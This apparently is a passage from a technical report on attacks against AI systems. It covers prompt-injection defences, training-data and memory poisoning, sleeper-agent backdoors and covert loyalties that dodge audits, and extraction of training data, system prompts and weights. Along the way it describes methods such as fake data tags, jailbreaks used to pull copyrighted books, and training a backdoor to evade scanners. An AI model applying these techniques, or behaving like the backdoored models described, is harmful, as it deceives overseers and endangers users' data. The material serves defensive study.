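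Models from the same company can differ considerably. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, Sol failed against indirect attacks nearly 14 times as often as Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks in the previous generation. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the model has to use outside text, such as an email, to do its job while ignoring any orders in it.

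Anthropic's figures from February 2026 show that repeated attempts make prompt injection much more likely to succeed. In one of its tests, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In June, Anthropic said its newer Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

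### Teaching the model whom to follow

One defence, often called an instruction hierarchy, ranks instructions by their source. The developer trains the model to put the system prompt above the user's requests, and to treat text from tools and documents as information with no authority. If an email contains an order, the model should mention or ignore it, but not carry it out. This training is probably a large part of why recent models resist prompt injection better, and it adds little computation once the model is in use.

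The model learns this ranking in training, and unfamiliar wording can still make it fail to apply it. The open models in the Arena were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models, and they included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. A ranking also doesn't settle what to do when the user wants the agent to act on outside text. If a user writes "deal with the requests in my inbox", the agent has to follow some instructions from other people and judge which ones the user would accept.

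The software can help by marking untrusted text, for instance by putting it between tags and telling the model that anything inside them is data. Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder, according to David C. An attacker may imitate the markers so that their text seems to come after the data. In the Arena, such fake formatting was one of the more successful strategies against Claude and GPT models, and attacks that used it worked about 30% of the time when the researchers reran them across models. Software can remove counterfeit tags or use markers that the attacker can't guess, but the model still reads the marked text and may still act on it.

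### Looking for injections

A detector examines text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an injection. The weakest kind is a list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can word the same order in many ways. Trained classifiers do better, but EchoLeak's email got past one by resembling normal business correspondence. This problem is hard to avoid because real emails often contain instructions. "Please send me the latest figures" is harmless from a colleague but possibly an attack from a stranger, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which. Nasr and colleagues' success with adaptive attacks is another reason not to rely on a detector alone.

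David C also recommends logging what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it calls. An attacker usually needs several tries to get the wording right, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attempts. As with account monitoring, logging won't catch someone who practises on their own copy of the product.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The remaining approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and to restrict what happens next with ordinary software that doesn't read the attacker's text as instructions. OWASP and the NCSC both recommend this. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can't delete a user's messages, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able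 to either. This rule would have stopped the tool call in the email example, but it would also stop the agent from doing many useful things, such as filing a stranger's invoice in the right folder.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every tool call against rules the developer has set. For example, the rules might forbid sending the contents of a private file to an address that came from an email.

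To check for urgent messages, the first model might write a program that fetches the mail, uses the second model to classify each message as urgent or not, and lists the urgent ones. The program has no step that marks a message as read, and the attacker's email can't add one because the first model never receives it. This protection comes from the system's structure and doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

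The attacker can still affect the information itself. Their email might cause the second model to classify an advertisement as urgent. If the program gives the second model all the messages at once, the email might also cause it to leave out the one about the contract, and the user would miss the deadline. Checking each message separately avoids this, but not every task can be split up this way. CaMeL also works best when the first model can plan the task in advance. With "deal with the requests in my inbox", the right steps depend on what the emails contain, so the system has to let outside text influence the plan or ask the user. Someone also has to write the rules. Rules that are too loose allow harmful actions, and rules that are too strict lead to so many approval requests that the user may start accepting them without reading.

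## Poisoning of training data and stored knowledge

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants data that a system will learn from, or will store and look up later. The effect can therefore last much longer than that of a prompt injection, which works only while the planted text is in the model's input.

Poisoners have one of three aims. They may want to make a model worse in general, for instance by adding mislabelled emails until a spam filter becomes useless. They may want to change its answer on particular inputs, such as emails from one sender. Or they may want a backdoor, which has no effect until the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an unusual phrase. General damage is the easiest to notice because it lowers the model's score on any accuracy test, while the other two can leave that score almost unchanged.

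### Choosing data to control a model

A poisoner has to predict what training will do with the data, which makes poisoning an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise over *P* the value of *A*(θ(*P*)), where θ(*P*) = argmin over θ of Σ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)

*P* is the set of poisoned examples, and the sum runs over both these and the clean data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which produces the weights θ(*P*). In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *P* to minimize a loss *A*, which is low when a model with those weights does what the attacker wants.

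To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each small change to a poisoned example affects the whole training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls this intractable for deep networks and approximates the solution instead. Many attackers avoid the calculation by picking examples that should obviously teach the behaviour they want.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took this simpler approach with a classifier of handwritten digits:

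1. They chose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digits are always dark.
2. They copied a random share of the training images and added the trigger to the copies.
3. They gave each copy the wrong label they wanted, such as "5" for a 1.
4. They trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

The trigger never appears in the original images, so the network can fit both sets by learning an extra rule. On clean images, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned images. On images with the trigger, it gave the chosen wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time.

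Gu and colleagues then backdoored a road-sign detector. When a stop sign had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed limit sign 90.3% of the time. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

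In this scenario, the attacker is a company that trains networks for customers, or someone who uploads a trained network for others to download. A customer usually tests the network on images they kept back, but those images don't contain the trigger.

Retraining didn't fully remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the American detector on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might do. Its accuracy on signs with the yellow square was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a clean network retrained the same way. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing the network over, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

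### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning uses only correctly labelled examples, so it avoids errors that a person checking the training data might notice, such as a 1 labelled "5". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used it in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) to change a classifier's answer on one chosen image.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a dog, *t*, as a cat. They start with an ordinary photograph of a cat, *b*, and look for an altered version *x* that minimises

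‖φ(*x*) − φ(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here φ is the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer. The first term brings the altered cat image's representation close to the dog's, while the second keeps its pixels close to the original cat image's, and β balances the two terms. Someone who labels the altered image will correctly call it a cat. Training on it then leads the network to classify images with this representation as cats, including the dog photograph, which the attacker never touched.

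One poisoned image was enough when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. φ doesn't change during this retraining, so an attacker who has the same network can calculate it in advance. If the victim trains all the layers, φ shifts during training and can separate the altered cat from the dog. For this case, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint watermark of the target. *MetaPoison* reports the first success against networks that victims trained from random starting weights.

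### How poison gets into the data

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the images. If a website's domain expires after someone compiles the list, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Dataset compilers can prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each image so that downloaders can discard any that have changed, though this also discards images that changed for innocent reasons.

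The paper's other attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets built by copying sites such as Wikipedia at predictable times. An attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the copy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that Carlini's team argued an attacker could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

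Public comment sections would give attackers access to many more sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public crawl of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. Automated commenting could cover that many pages, although sites that block bots would raise the number needed. Advertisements were useless for this because their text doesn't appear in the converted pages.

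Attackers may also get access to the data used in later stages of training. Companies fine-tune models on users' ratings and on examples written by contractors, and an attacker could pose as a user or a contractor. These datasets are much smaller than a web crawl, so each example has more influence, but they are harder to get into and easier to check.

Checking training data may not prevent poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, through fine-tuning data that never openly mentioned it. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack. These defences filter or rewrite the data, and one used a language model that was given exact details of the attack.

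### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published evidence against the idea that poisoning gets harder as models grow. It had seemed to get harder because earlier researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned documents.

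They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a computing budget. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

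The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That total stayed the same while the clean data grew:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the smaller share of poisoned data. The clean data also contained nothing that would teach the model to respond differently to the trigger.

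The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in other settings too. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also planted the same behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

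This makes it harder to defend a model by adding clean data. A filter that removed 60% of the poisoned documents would have cut 250 to 100, too few for the attack to work, but the attacker could respond by planting 625.

Still, 250 documents is not a general threshold. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show that so few documents could teach a large model to steal data. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Combining the result too directly with Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments would be a mistake, since their planted comments averaged under 40 words. At that length, 250 comments would contain roughly 12,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

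The percentage of poisoned data does matter for some attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Their main attack had no trigger, so the clean examples probably kept the model's general behaviour closer to normal. A backdoor avoids this because it changes only the model's response to a trigger that the clean data doesn't contain.

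### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That fine-tuning might remove the backdoor, but if none of the training examples contains the trigger, the loss doesn't directly penalise it. The backdoor may then weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

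*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in Claude models, including one that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, using inputs that produced the bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that this could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The model can learn to respond only to the exact trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

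Souly and colleagues had more success with removal. They fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't prepare them.

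This may explain a 2024 result from Yiming Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning mostly removed backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, but a backdoor that made it produce gibberish survived. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, but normally none about gibberish. *Sleeper Agents* is harder to compare because the researchers added its backdoors by fine-tuning finished models.

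Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a victim might type on their own.

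The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end, so the later stages did not weaken the backdoor. With the rare string, the final rate was 10.5%. A single try would succeed much less often, about 8% and 0.3% of the time respectively if all prompts were equally vulnerable. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

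Poisoned text that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Text that states the link is also harder to filter out, because it resembles ordinary technical writing.

The attack used far more poison than the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. A useful attack on an agent seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish, although the 1.4% comes from a single training run.

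Researchers have found conflicting effects of model size on whether poisoning survives later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model and 92.7% with the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with poison that made models favour one company over its rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it raised the preference for that company by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Fine-tuning may affect a general preference more than a response to a rare trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments on software-engineering agents that survival also depends on how the backdoor is planted. These results don't establish what would happen in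 a model hundreds of times larger.

### Planted entries in stores and memories

An attacker can also poison the documents a system looks up, and this attack works without training the model. Many assistants search a store of documents before they answer. The software converts each document and the user's question into embeddings that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

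A planted document works only if it ranks high enough for the software to retrieve it and its content then changes the answer. If a document about hotel bookings is retrieved for 60% of questions on the subject and misleads the model half of those times, the attack succeeds on 30% of those questions. An attacker can raise the retrieval rate by wording the document like the questions users are likely to ask.

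If the planted text contains instructions, the attack is also a prompt injection. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot's search retrieved an email containing the attacker's instructions. But the text may also just be false. Someone who can edit a company's internal wiki could change a supplier's bank details, and an assistant might pass them on to the accounts department. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this change because the entry doesn't contain any.

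Some agents also write notes for themselves and reload them in later sessions. If an attacker gets a false note into this memory, such as "the user has approved payments to this account", it can affect the agent's work long after the email that carried it is gone. Hu and colleagues cite *AgentPoison* (2024), in which researchers planted backdoors in an agent's memory or document store, so that a trigger in the user's request made the agent retrieve the planted entry.

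The company can delete a planted entry once it finds it, but removing a backdoor from a model's weights may require retraining. Finding the entry is much easier if the system records who wrote each entry and which ones it used for each answer. The company can also keep strangers' text out of the store, or require a second source before the system acts on a payment detail. These checks may miss an entry that an attacker plants through a trusted employee's account.

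### Testing with a harmless trigger

A red team shouldn't test poisoned text by releasing it on the web, because other people's models might learn from it. Graf and colleagues tested their comments on simulated sites for a similar reason. To test whether auditors could find a backdoor, a red team can plant a harmless one in a private copy of the model. For example, it could make the copy switch to French after a nonsense phrase, much as *LLM Forensics* (2026) did with two small models.

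The red team would train a clean copy in the same way, and check that the trigger works and that neither ordinary prompts nor similar phrases set off the behaviour. It would then give both copies to auditors who don't know which is which. Without the clean copy, the red team can't tell whether the auditors are detecting the backdoor or just finding something odd in every model.

In a more demanding version of this test, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to covertly favour a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain views. In two of their harshest tests, the auditors questioned the models directly or supplied the start of an answer for them to complete. These and three similar methods revealed the loyalty only when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate was 17%, from only 30 responses.

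Examining the training data worked better. The researchers had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which could still be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would almost never include any of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study, so a developer would have to screen the whole dataset.

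### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. An auditor who tried a million per second would need about four years to test them all, and the trigger might be longer. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared.

The jailbreak searches described earlier are much more efficient than this because they keep changes that bring the target model closer to the goal. With a precise backdoor, two of the three tokens may have no visible effect, so the auditor can't tell that a guess was nearly right. More ordinary test prompts don't help much either. Ten thousand safe answers are good evidence that a model rarely misbehaves on similar prompts, but the attacker can choose a trigger that doesn't occur in those prompts.

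Auditors can also let the model write freely and hope that it repeats some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a harmless backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

Auditors can detect backdoors better when they have the model's weights. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, then checks whether any phrase in it produces unusual outputs and unusual patterns inside the model. It can't scan models whose weights are private. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the suspect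 model, by studying its weights using the trusted model it came from. This method often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first among tens of thousands of candidates. But an attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoor to remove this signal without making the backdoor less effective.

Monitoring a model in use doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the trigger has to appear before the backdoor can do anything. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's actions in ways that also help against prompt injection. These limits could block a download of the attacker's program whatever the trigger was. They would help much less against a coding agent that had learned to put subtle flaws in its code, since each of its commands could look like normal work.

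## Extraction of training data, hidden prompts and models

Extraction attacks recover information that a model's owner meant to keep private, such as training data, a system prompt or the model's weights. The EchoLeak attack stole data from documents the assistant could look up. A model can also reveal text it cannot look up, because training left a copy in its weights.

### Memorisation and exposure

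A language model has to memorise some things, such as the dates of famous battles. Memorisation becomes a privacy problem when it extends to details that don't help the model with anything else, such as a stranger's phone number.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, trained a small language model on five megabytes of financial news plus one added sentence containing a social security number. When they gave the model the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits, it produced the remaining digits. The model had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset.

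To measure this effect, they proposed planting a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester uses the model's probabilities to rank the canary among all the secrets of the same format, from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank

where |*R*| is the number of possible secrets. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. If the model has learned nothing about it, its rank is random, and half the time the exposure will be below 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need if they tried the likeliest secrets first.

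Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number, called a canary, in a model's training data. It ranked first among the possible numbers, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. An attacker who generated a number by taking the most probable digit at each step would have missed the canary, because it began with 2 and the most probable first digit was 0. Exposure can therefore reveal memorisation that simple prompting would not. Researchers still use the same formula to detect memorisation. For example, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models.

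Ranking every candidate takes too long when the secret is long, so testers usually compare the canary with a random sample of candidates. A sample of 1,000 can't measure an exposure much above 10, since the canary may rank above all 1,000. In that case, the tester fits a curve to the sample's probabilities and extrapolates.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. A canary that appeared once had negligible exposure, and even one that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of 10, far too low for the canary to be extracted. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary that appeared four times.

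Models can memorise training data even when developers don't train them for too long. In these experiments, exposure rose early in training and peaked at about the point where the model did best on new text, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. Differentially private training solved it by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Developers may also be able to reduce memorisation with less loss of accuracy by choosing different training settings, because two sets of settings that gave almost the same accuracy led to very different exposures.

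### Generating text and ranking it

An outside attacker can't plant a canary and usually doesn't know what secrets there are to find. They can instead have the model generate a large amount of text and look for memorised passages. Memorised text tends to have a low loss, meaning that the model assigns it a high probability, but so does repetitive text, such as a single word repeated a hundred times.

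*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) mentions one solution, which is to compare the model's loss on a text with the text's size after compression by zlib, an ordinary compression program. Suppose the loss is 40 bits on a repeated word and 60 bits on a block of contact details, and zlib compresses them to 160 and 1,500 bits. The ratios of loss to compressed size are 0.25 and 0.04, so the attacker would examine the contact details first. They are much more predictable to the model than their content would explain, which suggests that they were in its training data.

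Ranking reduces the number of texts to check but doesn't prove that any of them came from the training data. The attacker still has to check the top candidates, for instance by searching for them on the web.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the data had that disease.

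Loss alone is a poor guide here too, because a nursery rhyme is easy to predict whether or not it was in the training data. The attacker needs to know what the loss on this particular record would be with and without training on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, estimates this as follows:

1. Train many reference models similar to the target, each on a random half of a large pool of data.
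2. Measure the loss on the record for the models that trained on it and for those that didn't.
3. Measure the target's loss ℓ on the record and calculate which group it fits better:

Λ = *p*(ℓ | record in the training data) / *p*(ℓ | record not in the training data)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 with the record and 2.4 without it, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.05, Λ is about 4.5. This raises the probability that the record was in the training data from 50% to 82% if half of the records under test were in it, but only from 1% to 4% if one in 100 was.

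Researchers have disagreed about whether such tests work on large language models at all. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen record from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Hayes and colleagues recount that several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8. Those studies took their outside records from text published after the model was trained, so a test could do well just by distinguishing newer text from older. When the training records and outside records came from the same pool, the tests often barely beat guessing. Most of these tests used no reference models, because training even one large language model is expensive, so the poor results could have been due to weak attacks.

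Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million documents each. They used 128 reference models for each main attack. When models went through their training data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was highest for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model.

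The attack worked better when training data was repeated. On a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data, but 0.744 when the same kind of model was trained twice on half the data. Records that appear several times in the training data, perhaps because many websites copied them, may therefore be easier to detect than these averages suggest.

So membership tests can beat chance on language models, but not by much under ordinary training conditions. An attacker is also unlikely to have 128 reference models comparable to a leading commercial model. Weaker tests that don't use them should perform worse, so a model's low loss on a document is poor evidence that the company trained on it.

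An attack with unimpressive average results could still identify a few records with confidence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this for well-trained models. With measures against overfitting and a realistic share of members, LiRA's positive results became much less reliable, and the records it flagged most confidently were not stable. Its scores were still useful for ranking records by risk, which can help a developer decide which to examine.

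### Recovering books

A long passage that matches the original is much better evidence than a low loss, since a model would almost never produce it by chance. Developers commonly test for such matches by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence from the training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

This test doesn't work well for whole books. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it will reproduce 50 tokens without a mistake about 60% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. Chat models also tend to respond to a passage instead of continuing it, so they can fail the test even if they have memorised the text.

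In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model without chat training, after supplying only a short opening. Because they had the weights, they could use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once instead of committing to one token at a time.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on four commercial models, without access to weights or probabilities. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the next part of the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used Best-of-N jailbreaking to get the first reply.

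They counted only passages of at least 100 matching words, allowing for small gaps. This excluded short phrases that a model could have produced by coincidence. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from one run per model in August and September 2025:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
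| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers adjusted the settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. The book was also unusually easy to recover. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorised them heavily, but most of the runs recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13, and for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training.

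A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced no passage of that book long enough to count as extraction, although the text it generated had similar characters and events.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show that it had memorised little of the book. A refusal can keep memorised text from a user without removing it from the weights, and the researchers found that starting from later chapters and retrying after refusals could bring out more of it.

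Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

Such results could matter in copyright cases. In two US rulings, judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court found that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling is under appeal.

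### Hidden system prompts

Some companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, but a user may be able to get the model to repeat or paraphrase its prompt. The model might instead make up a plausible one. If it gives the same wording in several conversations, the text is more likely to be real. A red team working with the developer can compare the extracted text with the original.

A filter can block replies that contain a hidden prompt's exact words, but it may miss a paraphrase or a translation. The prompt can also leak without appearing in a reply, because it affects the probability of every possible next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a way to recover a hidden prompt from these probabilities, collected over several steps of the reply.

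Developers should therefore assume that users may learn what the system prompt contains. Passwords don't belong in it, and ordinary software should enforce any rule about what a user is allowed to do.

### Solving for a model's weights

An attacker stealing a model may want a copy that does the same job about as well, or one that gives the same output for every input. If the model is simple and returns probabilities, an attacker can make an exact copy with very few queries.

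Logistic regression is a common method for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

The attacker chooses the inputs and can calculate the left side, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and *b*. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others.

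Suppose a model has two inputs. The attacker sets both to 0 and gets a probability of 26.9%, which makes the left side −1, so *b* = −1. They then set only the first input to 1 and get 73.1%, or +1 on the left side, so *w*₁ = 2. Finally, they set only the second input to 1 and get 18.2%, or −1.5, so *w*₂ = −0.5. After these three queries, they can predict the model's answer to any input.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, introduced this attack and tested model theft on services run by BigML and Amazon. If a service returns only a label, the attacker learns whether the total is above or below the cutoff, but not by how much, so they need more queries and the copy may be less exact.

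Neural networks also take more work to copy because their equations have no direct solution, so the attacker has to fit the copy by trial and error. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that perfectly copying a network with a single layer of 20 units takes an average of 54,100 queries. It adds that companies often update their models daily, so a perfect copy may soon be out of date.

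### What logits reveal about a language model

No known method recovers all the weights of a large language model, but those in its last step are easier to recover. This step takes a list of *h* numbers, the model's internal summary of the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The number *h* is the model's hidden width, which is a clue to its overall size. It is usually several thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

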